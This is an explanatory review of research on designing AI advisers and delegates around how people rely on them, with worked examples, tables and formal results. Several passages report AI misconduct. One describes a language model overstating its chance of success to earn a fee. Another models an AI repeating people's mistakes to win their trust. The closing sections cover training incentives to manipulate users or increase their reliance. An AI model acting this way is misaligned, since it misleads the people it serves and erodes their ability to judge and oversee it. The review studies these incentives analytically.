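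Gains in expected utility were often larger for less accurate people. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the gain on the credit risk data was 0.133 instead of 0.013. On most datasets the gains shrank as the penalty for errors increased, because the person then accepts less advice. Bansal and colleagues did not report realized utility for these variations.

#### Why the two measures disagree

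Bansal and colleagues call the problem a loss-metric mismatch, meaning that the quantity an AI is trained to improve differs from the one used to judge it. They first checked whether the training algorithm had got stuck on a suboptimal model. They cut each dataset down to its two most informative features so that they could search all linear models exhaustively. The mismatch remained, with expected utility rising on all six datasets and realized utility falling on five.

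When Bansal and colleagues searched directly for the models with the highest realized utility, the best ones gained only 0.005 on the hospital data and 0.007 on the reoffending data. On the two credit datasets, the models they found did slightly worse than the ordinary model on new cases, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. With models this simple, there was hardly anything to gain on the real data.

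The training formula may also be to blame. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of a group of cases. If it reports 80% confidence, the person accepts its answers and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case on average. But the formula credits the AI with only 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. It would credit 0.5 if the AI reported 60% and left the cases to the person, and 0.6 if the AI claimed to be certain. The calibrated report therefore earns the lowest score of the three, although Bansal and colleagues say that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence. An AI that reports 60% instead of 80% improves its training score but lowers the person's actual payoff from 0.6 to 0.5, which fits what happened on the credit risk data.

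The clearest success was a neural network on the Scenario1 data. Trained with log-loss, it was right on every case but had a realized utility of only 0.854, because its confidence was low on many cases and the person had to solve those herself. After retraining, its accuracy fell by 10 points but realized utility rose to 0.911. Even here, raising the network's stated confidence might have been a simpler remedy, since all its original answers were right. The title of Bansal and colleagues' paper asks whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate. In the published version, they softened their answer from "No" to "not necessarily".

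### Choosing which errors the AI makes

Developers can also fit an AI to people by adjusting how readily it raises an alarm, without giving it a new training objective. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports research on Alzheimer's disease. Players watch video clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. On their own, they correctly identified 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones.

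Each player then worked with one of three simulated AIs, each right on 75% of the clips. One was equally accurate on both kinds of vessel. Another caught 95% of stalls but recognized only 55% of flowing vessels, and the third had the opposite pattern. The AI that caught stalls should have been the best partner, because players were weak at spotting stalls and it made most of its errors on flowing vessels, which they could judge well themselves.

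Players' average accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. It rose from 68% to 77% with the stall-catching AI and from 66% to 72% with each of the other two, but the differences between the AIs were not statistically significant. Only medium-skilled players showed a clear effect. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the stall-catching AI and by about 4 points with each of the others, though only eight of them used the stall-catching AI. Beginners improved by about the same amount with all three AIs, and the nine best players stayed at 88%.

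### Training for the cases where people are unsure

Bansal and colleagues assume that people decide whether to rely on the AI by looking at its confidence. But the players in the quiz tournaments made little use of the AI's stated confidence, and people generally rely on AI more when they doubt their own answers. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) therefore bases its model on the person's confidence. If her confidence in her own answer, *C*, is above a threshold τ, she keeps her answer. Otherwise she adopts the AI's. This rule is called confidence-gated reliance.

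If developers knew τ, they could train the AI only on the cases where *C* is at or below it. Usually they don't, and the threshold may vary between people and from one decision to the next. Let *F*(*C*) be the probability that the threshold is below *C*, so that she keeps her own answer. The expected loss on a case is then:

*F*(*C*) × her loss + (1 − *F*(*C*)) × the AI's loss

Training can only change the second part, so each case should have a weight of 1 − *F*(*C*) in the training data. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the weight is 1 − *C*. A photo that people are 90% sure about gets a weight of 0.1, and one they are 30% sure about gets 0.7.

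In simulations, this method helped most when people and the standard AI were good at the same cases. If the standard AI was already strong where people were weak, retraining changed little. Weighting by people's confidence also worked better than weighting by their accuracy when the two differed. A person who is confidently wrong will ignore the AI, so improving its advice on that case doesn't help.

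#### An experiment with people

Mahmood and colleagues then tested the method on photos of five easy kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and five dog breeds that most people find hard to tell apart. To estimate confidence, they collected 4,644 classifications of 500 photos, made by people without AI help, and measured how often people agreed on each photo. They trained another model to predict this agreement for the remaining photos.

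In the main experiment, 130 people classified photos with either a standard AI or one retrained with the confidence weights. The researchers split the photos in half by people's predicted confidence.

| Photos | Standard AI alone | Retrained AI alone | People with standard AI | People with retrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Less confident half | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
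| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The retrained AI was less accurate, but people made better decisions with it. This is stronger evidence for the main claim than Bansal and colleagues' results, because real people chose when to accept the advice. The retrained AI was much worse on photos people felt sure about, but its advice did not mislead them on those photos.

The gain depends on how limited the AI is. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both AIs early, at around 65% accuracy, because people could have added little to the accuracy of fully trained ones. Retraining moves accuracy from some cases to others, which helps only if the AI can't be accurate on all of them. Even in this experiment, people with the retrained AI did only 2 points better than the standard AI did alone.

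#### Counting the cost of contradiction

Confidence is an indirect sign of whether someone will accept advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, put the chance of acceptance, *p*, directly into the training objective. They also add a cost, α, for the time and effort an expert spends whenever the AI contradicts her. The total loss adds up two terms over all cases:

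*p* × (1 if the resulting answer is wrong) + α × (1 if the AI contradicts the person)

When the AI gives no advice, the person's own answer stands. Suppose a clinician is wrong about a case and has a 40% chance of accepting a correction. Staying silent gives up that 0.4 chance of fixing the error, while correct advice carries a penalty of α, so the AI should speak up if α is 0.3 and stay silent if it is 0.5. The TeamRules system gives its advice as short if-then rules and stays silent if no rule applies or if the person would probably reject the advice.

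They tested TeamRules on simulated people, including some who judged loan applications from the FICO data. When contradiction cost nothing, the results depended on how well these people chose which advice to accept:

| When people accept advice | Errors without AI | With rules trained for accuracy | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| only where they are weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| mostly where they are weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
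| only where they are strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

People who accept the right advice do best with the most accurate AI, so training the AI around them gains nothing. For people who sometimes accept advice they don't need, an AI trained only for accuracy can be worse than no AI, and TeamRules helps a little. In the last row, the simulated people already make no mistakes in the cases where they accept advice, so the best strategy is to give no advice, which TeamRules learned to do.

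### When disagreement costs trust

These methods treat people's willingness to accept advice as fixed, but it may depend on how the AI behaves. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people know nothing about an AI's performance, how much they rely on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This effect changed once they learned how well the AI performed overall.

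So an AI trained only to help where people are unsure could undermine itself. It may contradict them so often on cases they feel sure about that they stop listening when they need help. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, extend confidence-gated reliance to include this risk. In their model, the person still keeps her own answer whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she adopts the AI's answer with probability *r*:

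*r* = 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of her confident judgments with which the AI disagrees. Let *H*₁ be her total loss on the cases she is confident about, *H*₂ the total loss she would have on the other cases without help, and *M* the AI's total loss on those other cases. Then:

team loss = *H*₁ + *M* + (*H*₂ − *M*)δ

The developer can't change *H*₁ or *H*₂, so training has to reduce *M* and δ.

For example, suppose a person errs on 40% of the cases she is unsure about. One AI errs on 10% of them, but it disagrees with 30% of her confident judgments, so she relies on it 70% of the time. Another errs on 15% but disagrees with only 10%, so she relies on it 90% of the time. Her error rates on these cases are:

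more accurate AI: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

more agreeable AI: 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 17.5%

She does better with the less accurate AI. Starting from the more accurate one, she loses 0.7 points for each extra point of AI error and gains 0.3 for each point by which disagreement falls. Giving up a point of accuracy therefore helps her only if it reduces disagreement by more than about 2.3 points, and in the example it reduces disagreement by 4.

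#### Agreeing is different from being right

An AI can't always win agreement by being accurate, because people are sometimes confident and wrong. Suppose that a share α of a person's confident judgments are right (this α is not the cost of contradiction above) and that the AI errs on a share *e* of the same cases. If the answers are yes or no and the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, then:

δ = α*e* + (1 − α)(1 − *e*)

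If α is 0.7, an AI that is perfect on these cases still disagrees with 30% of her confident judgments, as the more accurate AI in the example does. To reduce disagreement to 10%, it would have to repeat two-thirds of her confident mistakes. If α is 0.5, her confident judgments are no better than guesses, and making the AI more accurate on these cases doesn't change how often it agrees with her.

In the model, the AI does no direct harm by repeating the person's mistakes, because she ignores its advice on these cases anyway. A real person might listen to a correction, or become surer of a mistake when the AI agrees with it. Whether an AI should agree with people to win their trust is also an ethical question.

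### Can one model do both?

Amin and colleagues argue that a single AI can't be best both at agreeing with people where they are confident and at correcting them where they are not. They measure the trade-off, *T*, as the increase in the AI's loss on unsure cases for each unit by which further training reduces disagreement on confident ones. For a simple type of model, they prove that:

*T* ≥ (*k* / (2α − 1)) × (*d*꜀ / *d*ₐ) × (−cos φ)

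Here *d*ₐ is the distance between the model's current settings and those that agree best with people, *d*꜀ is the distance to the settings that correct people best, and φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest. The constant *k* depends on how sharply the losses curve. If the two goals conflict, *T* grows without limit as the model approaches perfect agreement. Near that point, further training hardly reduces disagreement, but the loss on the other cases keeps rising.

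A simulation of college admissions illustrates this. For privileged applicants, whom evaluators judge confidently, the test score counts three times as much as the grade average. For underprivileged applicants, the weights are reversed. A single formula based on these two numbers can't weight them correctly for both groups.

But this formula fails because it can't distinguish between the groups of applicants. No one is both confident and unsure about the same case, so a flexible enough AI that could distinguish the two kinds of case could agree with the person on one kind and correct them on the other. The proof therefore shows a limit on models that are too simple or lack the necessary information, and it is less clear that large modern models face the same limit.

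#### Two models and a routing rule

Amin and colleagues' solution is an ensemble of two models. The aligned model learns to predict people's own answers, mainly on cases where they are confident. The complementary model learns the true answers, mainly on cases where people are unsure. The person sees advice from only one model at a time.

Ideally, the system would choose between the aligned and complementary models based on the person's confidence, but it usually can't observe this. Instead, it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, a rule the researchers call the Rational Routing Shortcut. If the aligned model is 95% confident about a photo of a parachute and the complementary model is 60% confident, the person sees the aligned model's answer. For a photo of a dingo, the complementary model is likely to be more confident, so the person would probably see its answer.

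They prove that this rule comes within ε of the team accuracy of ideal routing, but two of the proof's assumptions already supply much of that result. The first is that the aligned model is at least as confident as the complementary model on every case where the person is confident. The second is that when the rule wrongly picks the aligned model on a case where the person is unsure, that model's chance of being right is at most ε lower than the complementary model's.

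They also estimate how much a second model helps. Let *p* be the share of cases on which people are confident, *D* the distance between the settings of the two models, and μ a measure of how quickly the loss rises as a model moves away from its best settings. Compared with the best single model, perfect routing reduces the training loss by at least:

(2α − 1) × μ × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*² / 2

A single model does worse than the two specialists because it has to compromise between them. The benefit of using specialists depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases in which people are confident. It is greatest when the two kinds of case are equally common. If people are confident about 90% of cases, *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Sending cases to the wrong specialist reduces the benefit further.

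In the admissions simulation, the ensemble received each applicant's group label, while the single model received only grades and test scores. Part of the ensemble's advantage came from this extra information. The gains shrank but did not disappear when the group labels were less reliable.

#### Gains with simulated people

For a more realistic test, Amin and colleagues returned to the photos of objects and dog breeds. They used the accuracy and confidence data from the earlier 4,644 classifications to simulate people. These simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

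| AI adviser | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble with the routing rule | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The reported relative gains are up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the standard AI and 6% (4.2 percentage points) over the single model trained on the team loss. Agreement alone was harmful, since the simulated people did worse with only the aligned model than with no AI.

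The ensemble was far more accurate than the others (82.6%, against 69.9% for the standard AI), so the comparison doesn't prove that it won by earning trust. As in the earlier experiment, training of the individual models had stopped early, at about human accuracy, and the ensemble combined two of them. A fairer test would compare it with a standard AI of equal accuracy. The ensemble alone also beat the team by 7.5 points, so these simulated people would have done better by accepting all its advice.

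The simulated people also lost trust exactly according to the formula, but real people may not. The formula implies that Mahmood and colleagues' participants should have relied less on the retrained AI, which was wrong on 36% of the photos they felt surer about, but there is little sign that they did. People without AI help were right on about 47% of the photos they felt less sure about. If participants adopted the AI's answer on a fixed share of such photos, whether or not it was right, their results imply that they did so on about 71% of them with the standard AI and 78% with the retrained one. These estimates are rough because the 47% comes from different people and photos.

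Each participant classified only 18 photos, so distrust may not have had time to build up. Still, real people with a single retrained AI reached 75% accuracy, about the same as simulated people with the ensemble. The complementary model on its own raised team accuracy over the standard AI by 7 points in the experiment, but by less than 1 point in the simulation. The models and photos were not identical, but the formula may exaggerate how much trust an AI loses by disagreeing, and therefore how much a second model would help.

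## Designing an AI to which people hand over whole decisions

When people review advice before accepting it, they can still reject a bad answer. A driver using a self-driving system can't approve each turn of the wheel in advance, and someone using a shopping agent may not want to check every purchase. An AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice is a delegate. A person has to decide whether to use a delegate before she knows what it will do, so she can base her decision only on what she sees of the case.

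Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* how to train an AI delegate so that the person and the AI together make the smallest errors. As with advisers, the AI that performs best alone may not be the best one to work with.

### What the person sees and what the machine sees

In the model, a set of yes-or-no features describes each case. The person knows some of these features and the machine has data on others, though a few may be available to both. For example, a driver may know about a nearby sports event, while the car has data on a hidden driveway that tends to cause accidents. Cases that match on every feature the person knows form a human category, and cases that match on every feature in the machine's data form a machine category.

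Each case has a correct action, which is a number, such as the highest price a shopping agent should pay. The loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and the correct one. A decision then proceeds as follows:

1. The person sees which human category *C* the case belongs to.
2. She compares her own expected loss in *C* with the machine's, and hands the case over if the machine's is lower.
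3. If she keeps the case, she takes the average of the correct actions in *C*, which minimizes her expected loss.
4. If she hands it over, the machine sees the machine category *K* and takes the action its designer chose for *K*.

Because she can't tell the cases in a category apart, she hands over all of them or none. If *P*(*C*) is the probability of a category, then:

team loss = the sum, over all human categories, of *P*(*C*) × (the person's loss or the machine's loss in *C*, whichever is lower)

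### A four-by-four example

Greenwood and colleagues illustrate the model with 16 equally likely cases. The rows are human categories, the columns are machine categories, and the numbers under K1 to K4 are the correct actions.

| | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Person's action | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| C2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| C3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
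| C4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |

In C1, the person's best action is 12, the row's average. She is off by 4, 12, 28 and 12, so her average squared error is 272. In C3, she is always right.

A designer who trains the machine on all cases should have it take the average of each column, which gives 14, 12, 40 and 10. In C1 it is then off by 6, 12, 0 and 10, for a loss of 70. The person hands over C1, C2 and C4 and keeps C3.

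The machine therefore never handles C3, but the 40s in that row raised its actions in three of the four columns. If the designer trains it only on the other three rows, its actions become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0.

| | Person alone | Machine trained on all cases | Team | Machine trained on C1, C2 and C4 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 272 | 70 | 70 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| C2 | 272 | 78 | 78 | 14.22 | 14.22 |
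| C3 | 0 | 590 | 0 | 1,048.9 | 0 |
| C4 | 272 | 70 | 70 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Average | 204 | 202 | 54.5 | 267.6 | 5.33 |

With the second machine, the team loss falls from 54.5 to 5.33, and no other machine would do better. Used alone, however, the second machine has a loss of about 268, compared with 202 for the first and 204 for the person, so a benchmark covering all 16 cases would rank it last even though it is the better delegate.

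### Choosing which categories to retain

The best machine depends on which categories people hand over, and what they hand over depends on the machine. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the designer can escape this circle by choosing a set of human categories for the machine to retain and yielding the rest to the person. For each possible set *R*, the designer trains a machine on the cases in *R* alone and calculates:

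loss(*R*) = the sum of *P*(*C*) × the person's loss over the yielded categories + the sum of *P*(*C*) × the machine's loss over the retained ones

The set with the lowest total gives an optimal delegate, and the person will choose to hand over exactly those categories (ties aside). With squared errors, yielding a category adds the variance of the correct actions along its row to the total. Retaining a set of categories adds the variance within each column, counting only the retained rows. The designer should therefore yield rows that are nearly uniform and retain rows that resemble each other. C3 is perfectly uniform and unlike the other three.

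Four human categories give only 16 sets to compare. A person who sees ten features has 1,024 categories, and the number of sets has more than 300 digits. The designer can't judge the categories one at a time, because adding one to a set changes the machine's actions for all the others in it.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. They start from a problem known to be hard, finding the largest group of members in a network who are all connected to each other. They turn each member into a human category and set the correct actions so that retaining two connected members reduces the loss, while retaining two unconnected ones increases it. So anyone who could always find the best delegate could also find the largest group.

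The problem becomes tractable when the correct action is a sum of two parts, *u* + *w*, where *u* depends only on the human category, *w* depends only on the machine category, and the two categories are independent. In each human category left to the person, the expected loss is then the variance of *w*, because the person can't see *w*. Across the categories the machine keeps, it is the variance of *u* among them, because the machine can't see *u*. If the human categories are sorted by *u*, the best set of any given size for the machine to keep is always a consecutive run, so there are few sets to check.

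Suppose four equally likely categories have *u* = 0, 1, 2 and 10, and *w* has a variance of 4. Retaining all four gives a loss of 15.7. Yielding only the category with *u* = 10 gives ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 0.67 = 1.5, which is the minimum. Retaining only two gives 2.1, and retaining none gives 4.

There is also an efficient method when either the person or the machine sees only a few features that the other doesn't. "Efficient" here means that the computing time grows moderately with the number of possible cases, but that number doubles with each added feature. Forty features produce over a trillion cases, and the method requires the designer to know the correct action in each.

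### Retraining on observed use

A designer who doesn't know which cases people will hand over can release an AI trained on all cases, see which ones people hand over, retrain it on those, and repeat. If nobody uses a flight-booking agent for business trips, for example, the designer can drop business trips from the training data and make the agent better at personal ones. A company may also do this without planning to, when it regularly retrains its AI on past interactions.

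Team loss never rises in this process. Retraining makes the machine better on the cases it receives, and the person then chooses again between the new machine and herself. Since the number of possible sets is finite, the process must stop. In the four-by-four example it finds the optimal delegate after one round, but it can also stop too early, as in this smaller example with four equally likely cases:

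| | K1 | K2 | Person's action | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 25 |
| C2 | 0 | 26 | 13 | 169 |

A machine trained on all four cases takes the actions 4 and 22. It is always off by 4, so its loss is 16 in both categories. The person hands over every case, so retraining changes nothing and the team loss stays at 16. A machine that took the actions 0 and 26 would be perfect in C2, and the person would handle C1 herself, which would lower the average loss to 12.5. To build that machine, the designer would have to make it worse at cases that people are happy to hand over. Usage data would give the designer no reason to do this, because people already use the machine for everything.

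Greenwood and colleagues simulated the process on random problems in which the correct action was a weighted sum of independent features. For each combination of features, they ran 1,000 problems and counted how often retraining found an optimal delegate. These are some of the results:

| | Machine sees 1 feature | Machine sees 3 | Machine sees 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees 1 feature | 39% | 69% | 86% |
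| Person sees 3 | 31% | 49% | 62% |
| Person sees 6 | 26% | 39% | 52% |

Retraining reached the optimum less often when the person saw more features, since there were more sets of categories to choose from. Even when it missed, it often came close. In a related simulation where the person and the AI saw the same number of features, retraining was nearly optimal once that number was large. However, weighted sums are a tractable kind of problem, and the researchers leave harder ones to future work. Retraining could do worse where the best delegate is also hard to compute.

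*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models a more complicated situation, in which several AIs compete. Groups of users move toward whichever AI serves them better, while each AI retrains on its current users. The movement can be partial. In one example, 20% of a group always stays with the same AI, however well the others perform.

#### Designing for adoption

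A company may care more about how often people use its machine than about team loss. Greenwood and colleagues show that these goals can conflict even when people choose perfectly. Suppose the correct actions are 9 and 10 in C1, and 0 and 19 in C2. The person's own loss is 0.25 in C1 and 90.25 in C2.

| Machine | Actions | What the person hands over | Team loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all cases | 4.5 and 14.5 | C2 | 10.25 |
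| Built for use everywhere | 9 and 10 | C1 and C2 | 40.5 |
| Optimal delegate | 0 and 19 | C2 | 0.125 |

The machine built for use everywhere has a loss of 81 in C2, which is high but still lower than the person's. She is right to hand over both categories and does better than she would alone, but the optimal delegate would reduce the team loss by more than 99%. The gap between the two team losses grows without limit as the correct actions in C2 move further apart.

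### Does the person know where the machine is better?

Greenwood and colleagues assume that the person knows, in every category, whether the machine's expected loss is lower than hers. They suggest she could learn this from experience or from other users. The assumption guarantees that the team does at least as well as the person or the machine alone, which real teams often fail to do.

An optimal delegate can lead to larger losses for someone who chooses badly. If the person in the four-by-four example hands over C3 by mistake, her loss there is 1,049 with the specialized machine and 590 with the ordinary one. The specialized machine is still the better choice unless she makes this mistake in more than about 43% of C3 cases. But she may be more likely to make it with a machine that has worked very well for her in the other three categories.

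*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people do carry such impressions over. In the experiment, 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first.

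When a participant's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This standard is strict, because someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities are related could reasonably expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Their estimates strongly predicted what they handed over to the AI.

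Participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one after every round, even when they had answered the question themselves. Outside the laboratory, people usually see how an AI performs only when they use it. Someone who wrongly believes that the AI is bad at one category of cases will keep deciding those cases themselves and never find out that they were wrong.

The machine could help by reporting its chance of success. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study someone who can complete a task herself or pay a fee to an AI that may fail. As with advice, she should rely on the AI only if its chance of success is above a threshold. But the AI earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, so it has an incentive to overstate its chance. A language model put in this position and told its true chance of success claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably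 fail. Models can also misjudge their chances without such an incentive. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and remained so as they worked through tasks with several steps.

### Reluctance to give up control

People may also keep a decision even when they know that the machine would do better. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that a model could represent this by having the person hand over a category only if the machine beats her by some factor, or by adding a penalty when the machine's actions differ from what she would have done. They don't prove that their results still hold with these changes.

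Suppose the person in the four-by-four example hands over a category only if the machine's loss is less than a quarter of hers, which here means below 68. She would never use the machine trained on all cases, because its losses are 70, 78 and 70, so the team loss would be 204. She would still use the specialized machine, which would keep the team loss at 5.33. Starting with the machine trained on all cases and retraining it on the cases she hands over would never produce the specialized one, because she would hand over none. Reluctance to use the machine can therefore make it more important to specialize from the start.

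Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, observed this reluctance in a bargaining game. In groups of three, 243 participants traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each participant played one game with each of three assistants built on the same AI model: an Advisor that proposed moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a Delegate that could act for the player. More participants preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly increased the groups' total earnings.

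The AI's offers created more joint value than people's own offers in all three games. However, players often changed or ignored suggestions from the Advisor and the Coach, while the Delegate's offers went out unchanged. Zhu and colleagues chose a game in which the AI was already better than people, so players had little to gain from reviewing its offers. If an AI is bad at some categories and people can recognize its errors there, reviewing its choices could be worth the effort.

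People can be reluctant to delegate even when they trust the quality of the work. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that users regretted handing over a task more because the agent had done something they hadn't authorized than because its output was wrong. They gave it wide latitude on low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to others. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also valued taking part in some activities themselves. Squared error leaves out both concerns, so a delegate that minimizes it may not serve people best.

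### Agents that carry out long tasks

Greenwood and colleagues' delegate makes one decision per case. An agent that writes software or plans a trip makes many, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users also give it considerable authority over how to do the work. The person must decide whether to delegate before she knows much about the situations the agent will meet. The agent's goals also matter more. Greenwood and colleagues assume that person and machine share a loss function, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people often delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees. The paper treats delegation as a choice made under uncertainty about the agent.

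The person can also hand over a task and check the result afterwards. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it, or delegate it and check the output. In their main illustration, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to her, failure costs her 6, and using the AI is free. If doing the task takes an effort of 1.5, her payoffs are:

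do it herself: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.5 = 3.0

delegate without checking: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

If she is poor at finding errors, checking isn't worth the effort, so she delegates and her success rate drops from 75% to 65%. At an effort of 1.3, she would have done the task herself. A very small difference between two workers can therefore lead to different behavior, and an employer who cares more about failures than the workers do will notice the drop. A colleague who can catch 60% of the AI's errors at an effort of 0.75 would check its output and redo the work when she finds an error, which would give her a success rate of 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 81%.

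As tasks get longer, more people will probably delegate them without checking the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while checking long and complex work remains expensive, so people will deploy agents without verifying the agents' work. The problem is smaller where software can check the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples.

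On a long task, the person can also take back control partway through. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study when she should do so, and when she should let the agent continue. They start from the observation that one error can lead to another, for example when a coding agent misreads a failed test, edits the wrong file and is then misled by the result. Their model describes the rate of errors at any moment as:

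error rate = baseline + the sum of contributions from past errors, each of which fades with time

Yan and colleagues found some support for this in records of real agents. In 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a separate benchmark, models that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than models that did not. The analysis was exploratory, and the coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 errors.

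They then trained a policy in a simulation to decide who should be in control. It tended to give control to the person after a burst of errors and return it to the agent after a quiet period. When the agent started in charge, the person controlled 46% of the project at the baseline setting. This share fell to 1% when past errors had half as much influence on later ones, and rose to 74% when they had one and a half times as much. The policy did better than leaving either one in charge throughout, but in the simulation the supervisor notices every error at once and checking prevents further errors. People supervising an agent for hours may miss the early errors that should prompt them to step in.

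Both of these models assume a fixed AI and address only how people should use it. Designing an agent around how people use it would be harder here than in Greenwood and colleagues' model, because what the person knows changes as the work proceeds. For example, if people take over whenever errors begin to accumulate, an agent retrained on the parts of the work they leave to it would get little practice at recovering from its mistakes.

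## The case that AI advisers gain from influencing the person who decides

In Amin and colleagues' model, an AI could sometimes improve a team's decisions by repeating a person's mistakes, because agreement made that person more willing to follow it in other cases. More generally, an adviser trained on outcomes can score higher either by giving better advice or by making people more likely to take it.

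### The value of being followed

Suppose that a person follows advice with probability *r* and otherwise makes her own choice. Let *V*ₐ be the value of the outcome if she follows the advice and *V*ₕ the value if she doesn't. Both are by the adviser's measure, which for an AI is whatever its training rewards. The adviser's expected payoff is:

*r* × *V*ₐ + (1 − *r*) × *V*ₕ = *V*ₕ + *r*(*V*ₐ − *V*ₕ)

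So the payoff rises with *r* whenever *V*ₐ is greater than *V*ₕ, meaning that the AI's advice scores higher than the person's own choice on the AI's measure. The AI's goal doesn't have to be selfish. The measure could be revenue for a sales assistant or patients' health for a diagnostic tool. In the hundred cases from earlier, the clinician gets 80 right alone and the AI gets 85. If she follows the AI in a random share *r* of their disagreements, she gets 80 + 5*r* right on average, so an AI rewarded for correct final decisions does best when she always follows it.

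An AI adviser rarely expects to lose anything if a person relies on it more. If it can predict what the person would do without advice, it can recommend exactly that, so its best advice is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the person's own choice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives an exception in which the adviser can only say "do B" although A is better by its measure, so more reliance leads to worse outcomes. A language model seldom faces that limit because it can recommend almost anything.

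The formula assumes that she is equally likely to follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. A clinician who can recognize the AI's errors follows it in only 15 of the 25 disagreements and gets 95 cases right, so she would make fewer correct decisions if she deferred more. An AI rewarded for actual outcomes would receive less reward if it encouraged her to do so. But an AI that scores her decisions by its own predictions would not detect the additional errors, because it lacks the information that led her to override it.

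### When training rewards influence

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out what a training objective gives an AI reason to control. A diagram contains the AI's decision, the utility that training maximizes and the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an incentive to control a variable *X* is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path of this form:

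AI's decision → *X* → utility

The AI cannot raise its utility through *X* without such a path, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, the incentive may exist, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on, so the system may gain by changing her opinions. The researchers suggest instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original preferences. The system then still earns more for posts she would like, but nothing for changing her preferences.

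For an adviser, the path to look for is:

message → reliance → final decision → reward

An AI trained for accuracy on recorded cases can't raise its score by influencing the person who decides, because that person's decisions don't affect the score. The same is true under Mahmood and colleagues' method, because it treats the person's willingness to accept advice as fixed. Amin and colleagues' objective rewards only accurate final decisions, but it still gives the AI an incentive to increase the person's reliance on it, because the AI's answers determine how much the person relies on it.

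An AI's incentive to influence people also depends on the length of time that training takes into account. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a system that optimizes over many steps could shift their behavior gradually. If training scores each reply separately, an AI isn't rewarded for encouraging reliance that would raise only the scores of later replies. The paper also stresses that a system may not act on an incentive, for example because it had too little data or training to learn how.

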